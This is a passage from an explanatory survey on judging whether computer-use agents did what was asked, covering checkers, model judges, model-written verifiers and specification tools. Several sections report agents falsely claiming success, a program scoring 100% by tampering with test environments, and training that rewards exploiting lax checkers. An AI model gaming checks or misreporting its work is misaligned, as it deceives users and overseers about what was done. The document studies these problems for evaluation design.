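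Questions are more useful before the agent has done much work. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in its best run on *OSWORLD 2.0*, so work based on a wrong guess can be expensive. However, the agent can discover some gaps only during the task, like the grouped text boxes or the new email in the expense task. By then the user may have left the computer. According to Steel.dev, GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on part of the same test. An agent that gets no answer could continue with the parts of the task that don't depend on it and leave the rest until the user returns.

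If nobody can answer and a wrong guess would do lasting harm, the agent should stop and explain why. It should also stop when the task is impossible, as some OSWorld tasks are by design. Some failures in *ElderBench* happened because AutoGLM kept searching for functions that the app didn't have instead of stopping.

Asking also assumes that the user knows the answer. The simulated user in *OSWORLD 2.0* has the relevant facts ready, but Miller suspected that the people in his experiments often hadn't worked out a complete solution. A person who asks for a new default font may not have considered whether she wants it in every future document.

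In *ElderBench*, Zhan and colleagues recommend that agents ask when an older person's request is unclear, but they tested only single requests without any follow-up, partly because people with little experience of technology can find it difficult to keep track of a long exchange. Someone who says "I can't see it, make it bigger" may find it no easier to answer a request for more detail than to describe the original problem. The agent could instead enlarge the text, which is easy to undo, and ask whether that is better.

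## How can anyone tell whether the agent did what was asked?

Someone who asks for larger text can see at once whether she got it. Other results are harder to judge because they are in a file, setting or account that isn't on the screen when the agent stops. The agent's own report is weak evidence, since agents sometimes claim success without having done the task. Researchers who test an agent on hundreds of tasks can't inspect every run, so they mostly rely on a checker, as *OSWorld* does, or on a model judge, an AI model that reads the agent's screenshots and actions.

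### What a checker reads

A checker reads the data behind the picture on the screen, not the picture itself. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes checkers for 33 desktop programs. Each program needs its own checker because programs make their data available in different ways. Browsers have a debugging interface that other software can query, and so does the office suite LibreOffice. Many programs keep their history or settings in a small database. A checker can also open the saved file.

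In one example, the agent has to enter the words "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent cells of a spreadsheet. If those cells are A1 and B1, a minimal checker in Python could be:

```
sheet = load_workbook("words.xlsx").active
passed = sheet["A1"].value == "alpha" and sheet["B1"].value == "beta"
```

This code distinguishes two filled cells from one cell containing "alpha beta", although they look almost the same on screen. It is too strict if the user would accept any two adjacent cells. It would also fail an agent that filled in the right cells but didn't save the file, so Wei and colleagues' software tries to save the work before checking it.

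The tasks have an average of 6.9 checks each. An agent's score on a task is the share of checks that pass, and the task counts as completed only if all of them do. GPT-5.4, the best agent tested, scored an average of 88.4% but completed only 68.3% of the tasks.

A list of exact checks can leave out part of the task. In one task, the agent has to arrange a piano piece for four instruments, and the instruction gives every note of the cello part. The checks Wei and colleagues print for this task count the instruments, the notes and the markings. They don't compare the pitches, so on their own they would pass a cello part with 16 wrong notes. The full checker may be stricter, because the printed checks are only a selection.

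### Faulty checkers in OSWorld

People wrote the checkers for *OSWorld*, and some of them are wrong. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, including faulty checkers and instructions that nobody could follow. It considers this error rate normal for AI benchmarks.

One checker is too strict. The user asks for cars available at Boston's airport "from the 10th to the 11th of next month" and doesn't mention a time, but the checker requires both pickup and return to be at noon, so an agent that leaves the search set to 10 a.m. fails. Another checker is too lax. The user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big to click on and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit". The sheet is at 260%, and the checker accepts any lower value. An agent would pass even if it zoomed out to 10%, where nobody could read the cells.

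A checker can also contain the wrong answer. In one task, the agent must calculate a value from a table after filling the gaps with the average. The checker's answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI got 25.27. Another checker looks for parts of the TripAdvisor website by their exact position in the page's structure, so it has the same weakness as the Selenium script for the university website.

The best agents now score about 90% on *OSWorld*, so a difference of a few points between them may come from how they happen to handle the faulty tasks.

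### A checker and a model judge on the same tasks

A model judge receives the instruction and a record of what the agent did. A long run can produce dozens of screenshots, so the judge first has to find the relevant ones. The judge in *OpenComputer* reads the list of actions and picks the steps most likely to provide evidence for each requirement. It then examines the screenshots from those steps and can request more.

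Wei and colleagues had people assess completed runs of 120 tasks, then compared their verdicts with those of the checkers and the model judge. The checkers matched the human verdict on 113 tasks and the judge on 95. The difference was smaller on individual requirements, 97.3% compared with 92.2%, but a mistake about one requirement can change the verdict on the whole task.

The judge did worse mainly because it had to rely on what was visible. In a dense spreadsheet, a screenshot may not show clearly which cell a word is in or whether a number comes from a formula. When an agent works in a terminal, a window for typed commands, an important error message may have scrolled out of view. A checker can instead look for the file the command should have produced.

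The comparison favours checkers in one respect, because Wei and colleagues kept only tasks that code could check completely and set aside 17 others. In a drawing program, for example, a checker can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist, but it may not be able to tell whether the arrow appears to connect the boxes. A judge that looks at the picture has a better chance of assessing this correctly.

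### What the checkers cost

An AI agent did most of the work that Wei and colleagues describe. For each program, the agent listed the data that software could read, then wrote an average of 17.7 functions to read or check that data. It tested the functions on the running program with correct and incorrect examples and repaired the ones that failed. Wei and colleagues don't report how much money or how many working hours the work took.

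These tests did not find every mistake, so the researchers had a strong agent attempt 450 fairly simple tasks and compared the checkers' verdicts with a model judge's. The checkers and the judge disagreed on 159 tasks, and the checker was at fault in 76 of them. Automatic repairs fixed 68 of the 76.

One repair was to the checker for darktable, a photo program. An agent had correctly added a tag to three pictures, and the judge had seen the tag on the screen, but the checker reported that the tag did not exist. The checker was looking in the wrong database file, because the current version of darktable stores tag names in a different one.

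Before the repairs, the checkers agreed with people on about 102 of the 120 tasks (85.2%), so more than half of their lead over the judge came from the repairs. The checkers will also need upkeep, because a new version of a program can move its data again.

### A judge that agrees with people

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate model judge for web tasks, the Universal Verifier, in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. They attribute its performance to four design principles.

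One way to judge whether the agent did what was asked is to write specific criteria that don't overlap. A model derives them from the instruction before it sees what the agent did, because otherwise it tends to tailor them to the agent's behaviour. Models also tend to add requirements that nobody stated, or to make several criteria depend on the same step, so that one early mistake loses points repeatedly. Some criteria are conditional. For example, when the task is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, the judge drops whichever criterion turns out not to apply. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better criteria produced about half of the improvement in the judge's agreement with people.

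Another principle is to score the agent's conduct separately from the outcome. The outcome is a yes or no to the question of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The conduct score is

(points earned on the criteria that apply) / (points available on those criteria)

Suppose finding the blueberries is worth 2 points, putting the right kind in the basket is worth 3, and paying is worth 2. The agent finds the blueberries and puts the right kind in the basket, but the shop requires a login that the user never provided. The agent gets 7 out of 7 for conduct, although the outcome is a failure.

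This depends on the third principle, distinguishing what the agent could control from what it couldn't. The agent's conduct score drops if it chooses the wrong product or gives up after one attempt, but not if a login page, a sold-out product or a closed business stops it.

Following the last principle, the Universal Verifier scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, then examines the most relevant ones for that criterion. Some older judges look at all the screenshots together, which makes it easy to miss a detail, and others look only at the last few. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's report, the Universal Verifier relies on the screenshot. In a separate step, it checks whether the agent did anything nobody asked for, such as adding a warranty to an order.

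The table compares the researchers' judge with two older ones. The researchers' own experts assessed the 140 in-house runs, and hired annotators assessed the 106 outside runs. The outside runs are the fairer test because the researchers refined their judge on the in-house runs.

| Judge and model | False passes, in-house | False fails, in-house | False passes, outside | False fails, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
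| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The false pass rate is the share of runs people considered failures that a judge accepted, and the false fail rate is the share of runs people considered successes that a judge rejected. With a newer model, the older judges were stricter but still accepted about a quarter of the failed outside runs. The Universal Verifier accepted far fewer, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful runs.

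Rosset and colleagues report that their judge agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. They measure this with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of runs on which two judges agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same number of passes but picked the runs at random. On the outside runs, the Universal Verifier agreed with people 88% of the time. But most of these runs were failures, so they would have agreed about 71% of the time by chance, and κ was 0.58. Between human annotators, κ was 0.53 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement, so people often disagreed about whether a task was done.

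The error rates for the outside runs also imply that people judged only about one in six successful. With so many failures, even a false-pass rate of 8% meant that more than a third of the runs the Universal Verifier passed were failures in the annotators' opinion.

Annotator error may explain some of the disagreement. After reading the judge's reasoning, annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues say the judge had pointed out failures that people had missed. Annotators may also sometimes have dropped a correct verdict because they found a detailed explanation persuasive.

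The judge also has to make assumptions about users. Rosset and colleagues assume that someone who wants a restaurant table usually won't mind which booking site the agent uses, even if she named one, and will accept a price of $5.95 rounded to $6. Such assumptions help when an instruction is incomplete. But a user who named a site because she has a voucher for it would disagree with a judge that counted a booking on another site as a success.

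An expert spent three weeks developing the Universal Verifier, which consists of about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. An AI agent that started without the prompts reached about 70% of the expert's result in roughly a day. Unlike the checkers in *OpenComputer*, the finished verifier doesn't need new code for each website, but a model has to read the screenshots of every run.

### Do the two results conflict?

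The two studies seem to disagree about model judges, but they tested different judges on different tasks, and neither compared the Universal Verifier with a checker. The judges' rates of agreement with people are also closer than the studies' conclusions suggest. The judge in *OpenComputer* matched people on 79% of its tasks, and the Universal Verifier matched them on 81% of the in-house runs and 88% of the outside ones.

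"As good as people" is also a modest standard when people disagree. They may disagree about whether a reasonable user would be happy with a restaurant booking, and reading a database wouldn't settle that. They have much less reason to disagree about whether cell B1 contains "beta", and a checker can be nearly perfect there.

Checking also depends on access. A checker can open a spreadsheet on the agent's computer, but an outside tester usually can't read an online shop's order database. Screenshots may then be the best evidence available, but a judge can't assess anything they don't show, however well it chooses them.

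### Can models write the checkers?

The AI agents that wrote the checkers for *OpenComputer* could test them on completed runs and get a second opinion from a judge. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed most of that help. They gave 19 models the instruction and environment for each of 222 tasks and asked them to write a checker without seeing a correct solution. The tasks involve software tools, stored data and program code, not graphical interfaces.

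The researchers then ran the checkers on 4,993 prepared solutions. Some were correct but unusual, some contained ordinary mistakes, and others tried to trick the checker. Depending on the model, the checkers accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the correct solutions, but rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the incorrect ones. To rank the models, Yin and colleagues use

score = % of correct solutions accepted + % of incorrect solutions rejected − 100

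A checker that rejects everything scores 0 + 100 − 100 = 0, so a model gets no credit for just being strict. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.1. Its checkers accepted 67.4% of the correct solutions and rejected 94.6% of the incorrect ones.

Checkers that rejected every solution to their task caused 87.9% to 96.0% of the false fails in the nine models for which Yin and colleagues analysed this. A single unjustified rule can make a checker reject every solution. In one task, an order contained three office items, but the checker counted only two because the list of words it used to identify office items did not include "headphones". It therefore rejected all nine correct solutions.

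The models tested their own checkers, but often with solutions that made the same assumption as the checker. One checker for a programming task prohibited changes to certain files that a correct solution may change. The model tested it with a solution that changed a different file, and the solution passed. In other cases, the model submitted its checker without ever getting a correct solution to pass. Giving GPT-6 Astra more time to reason hardly changed its overall score.

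Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tried to improve the checkers by giving better guidance to the model that writes them. Their software gives the model an exact description of the evidence the checker will receive, a library of rules for fields such as banking, and nine principles for writing checkers. One principle is to make each check as loose as possible while still distinguishing correct results from incorrect ones.

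This helped, for example, in a task where a bank customer had to prove her identity. An ordinary coding agent wrote a checker that accepted a conversation in which she gave her date of birth, even if the bank's database had no record of an identity check. Veritas wrote one that required the record. Zhang and colleagues also compared Veritas with seven other agent programs using the same model on four collections of tasks. On all four, Veritas's checkers agreed more closely with the official ones than the other programs' checkers did.

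But its checkers were still too strict. On Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks for agents that type commands, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, though they rejected 97% of attempts in which the agent did nothing.

### Why official checkers err the other way

Zhang and colleagues also examined the official checkers that come with six collections, by running them on solutions of known quality.

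| Collection | Tasks examined | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 tasks accept a nearly correct solution, and in 24 others doing nothing passes the database check |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks when part of the reference solution is missing |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 tasks accept a damaged result |
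| TB-Science | 70 | 3 tasks accept a damaged result |
| MCP-Atlas, which uses a model judge | 500 | The verdict changes on identical input in 72 tasks, and the judge rejects a correct paraphrase in 47 |

Most of the faults in the official checkers make them too lenient. One checker for a medical statistics task searches the agent's code for certain expressions but never runs the code, so it passes a solution that replaces the patients' survival times with random numbers.

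The difference probably comes from how people test a checker before they release it. Someone who writes an official checker usually has a reference solution and will notice if the checker rejects it. To find a false pass, they have to think of a wrong solution and try it. The models in *VerifierBench* and *Veritas* had no reference solution to reveal when a checker rejected everything.

This tendency has exceptions. The car-hire checker was too strict, and so were many of the tests in the SWE-bench audits, even though those tests accepted the reference solution. Checking that a test accepts the reference solution therefore catches only the crudest false fails, but trying it on several different correct solutions could reveal the rest.

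### When the verdict is the reward

A wrong verdict makes a test score misleading, and in training it can change how the agent behaves. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, with the checker's verdict as the reward, and training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely.

A common training method compares each attempt with others at the same task. Suppose an agent tries eight times to zoom out of the spreadsheet. It sets a sensible size once, shrinks the sheet to 10% once, and achieves nothing in the other six attempts. The lax *OSWorld* checker gives a reward of 1 to both attempts that changed the zoom, so the average reward is 0.25. The simplest version of the method subtracts this average from each reward, so those two attempts score +0.75 and the others score −0.25. Training then encourages the useless zoom as much as the sensible one. If the useless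 one is easier to find, the agent may learn to use it habitually.

A false fail discourages a correct way of doing the task, or at least doesn't encourage it. But if a checker rejects all eight attempts, they all get the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from them and the computing time is wasted.

False passes matter most when the agent is still weak, because most of its attempts are wrong. If the agent succeeds with probability *s*, and the false-pass and false-fail rates are *f* and *m*, the share of rewarded attempts that are actually wrong is

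(1 − *s*)*f* / ((1 − *s*)*f* + *s*(1 − *m*))

The table applies this to three pairs of error rates from the comparison of model judges.

| False passes and false fails | Wrong share of rewards, agent succeeds 10% of the time | Wrong share, agent succeeds 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 32% (Universal Verifier, in-house) | 12% | 1% |
| 8% and 31% (Universal Verifier, outside) | 51% | 10% |
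| 45% and 24% (WebVoyager with GPT-4o, in-house) | 84% | 37% |

With a weak agent, an increase in false passes from 1% to 8% makes about half the rewards wrong. This helps explain why Rosset and colleagues tolerated so many false fails. When they let an AI agent revise their judge, the software undid any change that increased false passes.

In *SCALECUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained computer-use agents with checkers that AI models had written. One model proposed a task and its checker, another reviewed them, and a third tried the task on a running computer. This produced more than 24,000 tasks, of which nearly 3,000 passed all the filters. In the full process, 94.5% of the checkers ran. Human experts examined ten of the agent's runs for each type of application and agreed with 82.5% of the verdicts.

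Roughly one verdict in six was wrong, so a checker that runs is not necessarily right. The agreement rate alone doesn't show how many of these errors were false passes. Training still raised the score of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 41.8% to 68.7% on *OSWorld*, which has its own checkers.

Before this stage of training, Lv and colleagues also removed tasks that the model almost always or almost never passed, because such tasks teach it little. This should also have removed most checkers that accept or reject everything. It wouldn't remove a checker with a loophole that the agent finds only some of the time, which is the kind that can teach the agent something wrong.

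Zhang and colleagues warn that a system trained on faulty verdicts will get better at exploiting the fault instead of doing the task. They cite an experiment in which a program scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks, because it could tamper with the environment where the official tests ran. The program was built to cheat, so the experiment shows that a checker can reward cheating but doesn't measure how often an agent would learn to cheat. Zhang and colleagues have not yet used their generated checkers in training, and the results from *SCALECUA* don't show how much better its agents would have become with more accurate checkers.

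## Can plain language and code be combined?

The models in *VerifierBench* had to write checkers without seeing a correct solution or being told when a rule was too strict. If the user is available, software can show her a proposed test and ask whether it is right. She writes a sentence, answers a few yes-or-no questions, and gets a check that a machine can run.

### Approving a proposed test

*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, which combines a plain-language description with tests to specify short Python functions. The user describes a function in a sentence. A language model writes many programs that might fit the description, and many tests that each pair an input with an expected output. TiCoder runs every test on every program and shows the user the most informative test. The user answers that the expected output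 is right, that it is wrong, or that the function has no defined result for that input. TiCoder discards the programs that contradict the answer and can then ask about another test.

The most informative test divides the programs evenly, because it eliminates about half of them whatever she answers. If *a* programs pass a test and *b* fail it, TiCoder gives the test the score

min(*a*, *b*) / max(*a*, *b*)

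A test that every program passes scores 0, and one that splits them equally scores 1.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example "Find the shared elements from two lists." A model could reasonably write any of the three programs below. The table shows what they return for three pairs of lists.

| Program | 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 2 and 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
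| Keep every item of the first list that is also in the second | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Pair off matching items one by one | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| List each shared value once | 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |

For the first pair of lists, a test that expects 2, 3 scores 0 because all three programs pass it. For the second pair, a test that expects 2, 2 scores 0.5. In Lahiri's example, the user doesn't want repeated values, so she rejects this test, which eliminates the first two programs. If she had approved it, the third pair of lists could have separated those two.

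The user may not have thought about repeated values when she wrote her request. TiCoder finds the question by comparing the programs, so it can't detect a choice that they all make the same way. If they all treat "Ana" and "ana" as different names, the user won't get a question about capital letters.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea with 15 programmers from industry and academia. In each of three tasks, the participants had to find the one correct program among five suggestions. They used a different version of the software for each task.

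| Result | No proposed tests | Approving or rejecting tests | Writing the expected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load, from 0 to 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Participants who approved or rejected tests did significantly better than those without tests. The improvement to 64% and the differences in time could be due to chance.

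One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0, but half of the participants who had to write the output wrote 3. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output approved it, but this doesn't show that they would have rejected 3. In another task, both proposed tests were wrong, and everyone who had to approve or reject them noticed. One of those mistakes was fairly easy to see, because the test accepted "Hello_world" although the description allowed only lowercase letters.

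If a user answers a question wrongly, TiCoder discards every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that users can skip a question.

The researchers had also chosen tests that eliminated one or two of the five suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how often TiCoder finds a useful question. To measure that, they ran it on two collections of problems with a simulated user who always answered correctly. In one collection, GPT-4's top suggestion was right for 67.1% of the problems before any questions and 81.6% after one. Four more questions added only about two percentage points. Real users would probably gain less, since they sometimes answer incorrectly.

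### From one case to every case

A test covers a single input. A postcondition states what must be true of a program's output for every permitted input. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, had models write postconditions from descriptions of functions. For a function that removes duplicates from a list of numbers, GPT-4 proposed two postconditions, which are equivalent to these:

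```
assert len(set(result)) == len(set(original))
assert all(original.count(item) == 1 for item in result)
```

The first requires the result to contain as many different numbers as the original list, which suits someone who wants to keep one copy of each. The second requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the original, which suits someone who wants to drop repeated numbers altogether, as the programmer in this example did. Lahiri gives a stricter version of the second condition, which also requires the result to include every number that occurs exactly once in the original. The table shows which outputs each condition accepts for the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4.

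| Output | First condition | Second condition | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 (what the programmer wanted) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 (nothing removed) | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Empty list | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 1, 1, 3, 4 | Fail | Pass | Pass |

A programmer who chooses the second condition correctly resolves the ambiguity in the word "duplicates", but that condition is also satisfied by a function that always returns an empty list. Even the stricter version allows the function to add a second 1.

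Endres and colleagues therefore measured two things. They counted a condition as correct if a reference program satisfied it in every test, and measured its completeness as

(wrong programs it rejects) / (all wrong programs tried)

GPT-4 wrote a correct condition for up to 96% of the problems, and the correct conditions rejected up to 81% of the wrong programs on average. The models' conditions also caught 64 past bugs in large Java projects. That is about one in eight, according to Lahiri, who worked on both this study and TiCoder.

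Later studies found further weaknesses. A program that calculates square roots using only real numbers can't satisfy "the result squared equals the input" for −4, so the specification also needs a precondition that excludes negative inputs. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) reports that 75.8% to 82.0% of the specifications written by Endres and colleagues' method were wrong because they ignored such limits on the input. When models also wrote preconditions, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would pass all the tests was as high as 97%. But passing a small set of tests is weak evidence that a specification is correct. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), models could generally write valid conditions, but additional, automatically generated tests exposed wrong ones that had passed the original tests.

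Some tools go further and prove that a program meets its conditions for every permitted input. Verus does this for programs written in Rust. As *VerusEval* (2026) points out, a proof doesn't show that the conditions are right. If the only condition for a sorting function is that its output is in order, Verus could correctly prove that a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

### Do people understand what they approve?

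The main objection to this approach is that people may approve a formal condition they don't understand. Lahiri acknowledges that only the user can decide whether a condition expresses what she wants.

Even experts can miss gaps in a specification. For the task of finding the elements two lists share, GPT-4 wrote a condition that required every element of the result to be in both lists and to appear only once. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but an empty result satisfies it even when the lists share elements. An automatic method found the problem by changing the outputs of correct examples and checking whether the condition still accepted them.

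*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people understand formal specifications of a robot's movements. These specifications can require, for example, that a robot stay out of an area between two times. The 62 participants included members of the public and people who work with formal methods. They had to decide whether every plan allowed by a specification would win a game of capture the flag, some allowed plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy the specification.

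On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly, compared with 33% expected from guessing among the three answers. They tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right when a specification was valid but wrong more than half the time when it allowed a plan that could lose. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but were particularly likely to be overconfident.

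Showing participants the conditions as a formula, a decision tree or English made no significant difference. The symbols were evidently not the only difficulty, since people also had to work out which plans the conditions allowed. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers claiming that people could easily interpret formal specifications, and found that none had tested this on anyone but the paper's own authors.

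The robot specifications were probably harder to understand than a condition about a list, so the 45% figure may not apply to ordinary software. But people also accepted many incorrect rules in the Daikon experiment that Barr and colleagues cite. TiCoder's users did much better, probably because they only had to judge one concrete case at a time.

Software could show people examples of what a condition allows instead of the condition itself. For example, someone who has just approved a formula meant to describe the elements two lists share could be shown a case the formula allows, in which the lists have an element in common but the result is empty. They could then decide whether that is acceptable without reading the formula, though the software would still have to find the right example.

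### Keeping the specification

In specification-driven development, the written specification remains the main document after the code is generated, whereas a TiCoder user no longer needs her initial sentence once she has a program. A developer describes what the program should do, often with a model's help, and the model generates the code. To change the program, she edits the specification and has the model update the code.

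Suppose a contact list program is generated from a specification that includes the sentence "Merge entries for the same person". The developer finds that the program has merged the entries for two different people called Ana Silva, so she changes the sentence to "Merge entries with the same email address". Anyone who works on the program later can see the rule without reading the code. If she had changed only the code, regenerating it from the specification could have brought the mistake back.

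Lahiri says that tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit make code easier to trace to a requirement, but that their specifications are informal, so a machine can't check the code against them. These specifications may also have the problems Yang and colleagues found with prompts, since a model can fill gaps differently each time it generates the code and can overlook requirements in a long document.

*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) connects a readable document more closely to the code. A model first writes a program from the user's request, and software translates the program into structured English, mostly by fixed rules. A model then compares this document with the request, highlights lines that may not match and asks the user about them. She can accept a suggestion, keep the line or explain what she meant, and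 the software changes the code accordingly. Once she approves the document, a checking tool searches for inputs that make the program violate properties stated in the document.

The researchers examined almost 400 bugs in programs by DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Over 80% were recognisable in the English version, and 43.6% to 46.7% of those came from requests that left something out. For example, a program might silently remove records that the user expected to keep. The first program solved between 28.7% and 73.2% of tasks, and the full process raised this to between 65.4% and 93.5%. However, experienced programmers judged which bugs were recognisable, and the people who would benefit most from the English version might miss some of them.

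Plain language and code are linked even more closely when the specification is itself in a formal language. Lahiri describes 3DGen, which uses AI agents to translate English descriptions of network data formats into a small language made for specifying them. A separate tool then converts the result into code that provably reads the data as specified. 3DGen has produced code for 20 standard formats. The approach resembles Thompson's 1966 idea that English can work like a formal language when its subject is narrow enough, although 3DGen needs a second language to make the meaning exact.

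### Structured calls and the screen

An agent that operates existing software can also combine the two by taking an instruction in plain language and carrying it out with code. Many programs have an application programming interface (API), a set of commands for other software to use. To insert a small table in Microsoft Word, an agent can click "Insert", then "Table", then a size. With an API, it can instead make a structured call, such as `insert_table(rows=2, columns=2)`, which names the operation and gives the values it needs. The user can give the same instruction in both cases.

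*AXIS* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that uses function calls where it can and the screen where it can't. Before receiving any tasks, the agent practised on Word by following help documents and exploring menus. It then turned useful sequences of actions into functions, replaced clicks with calls where possible, and tested the results. This produced 73 functions. On 50 Word tasks, the agent succeeded 84% of the time and took an average of 29.9 seconds, compared with 52% and 59.5 seconds for an agent that worked mainly through the screen. It still used the screen for around half of its actions.

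In a separate user study, people did five tasks by hand and with each agent.

| Result | By hand | Screen agent | AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks: success | 100% | 75% | 98.3% |
| Easier tasks: average time | 62 seconds | 105 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Harder tasks: success | 97.5% | 45% | 95% |
| Harder tasks: average time | 168 seconds | 156 seconds | 57 seconds |

The screen agent was slower than a person on the easier tasks and failed more than half of the harder ones. Current agents are much better at using a screen, so the difference in success may now be smaller. AXIS had also practised on Word, which has unusually thorough API documentation, so the results don't measure the benefit of structured calls alone.

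An agent can often avoid the screen even without special preparation. Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the screen work with typed commands and Python scripts. For example, it can install an extension for a code editor with one command. One spreadsheet task is to fill the blank cells in a range with the value from the cell above, which a short script can do:

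```
for row in sheet["B2:E30"]:
    for cell in row:
        if cell.value is None:
            cell.value = sheet.cell(cell.row - 1, cell.column).value
```

The script does in a few lines what could take dozens of clicks, but the instruction doesn't specify how to handle two consecutive blank cells in a column. The script fills both, because it has already filled the upper one when it reaches the lower one. If it works on the saved file, it may also miss changes the user has made on the screen but not saved.

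### Precise meaning or wider reach

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe the choice between calls and the screen as a trade-off between explicit meaning and reach. A call identifies the operation and its values, so the receiving program can check them, verify that the agent has permission and record what happened. A click specifies only a position on the screen, so its effect depends on what is there. But an agent can click on almost anything a person can see, including in old programs with no API.

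A narrow API can also limit what an agent can do. *What Is the Best Way for AI to Control a Computer?*, an essay by a developer who is building such a system, compares a command that can delete any file with one that can delete only a preview image in the current project. A mistake with the second command does much less harm. The developer proposes that agents write short programs using commands of this kind, so that the model doesn't have to decide on each of hundreds of similar changes separately. The developer concedes that models have seen far more examples of common terminal commands than of a new program's API, and may therefore make more mistakes with the API.

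Zhu and Cai recommend that an agent use structured calls where they are adequate and the screen otherwise, with the same rules for both. If an agent isn't allowed to delete a customer's record through a call, it shouldn't be able to do so by clicking "Delete".

A valid call can still do the wrong thing. If there are two March invoices, an email program can check that the attachment exists and that Ana's address is correctly formatted, but it can't determine which invoice the user meant.
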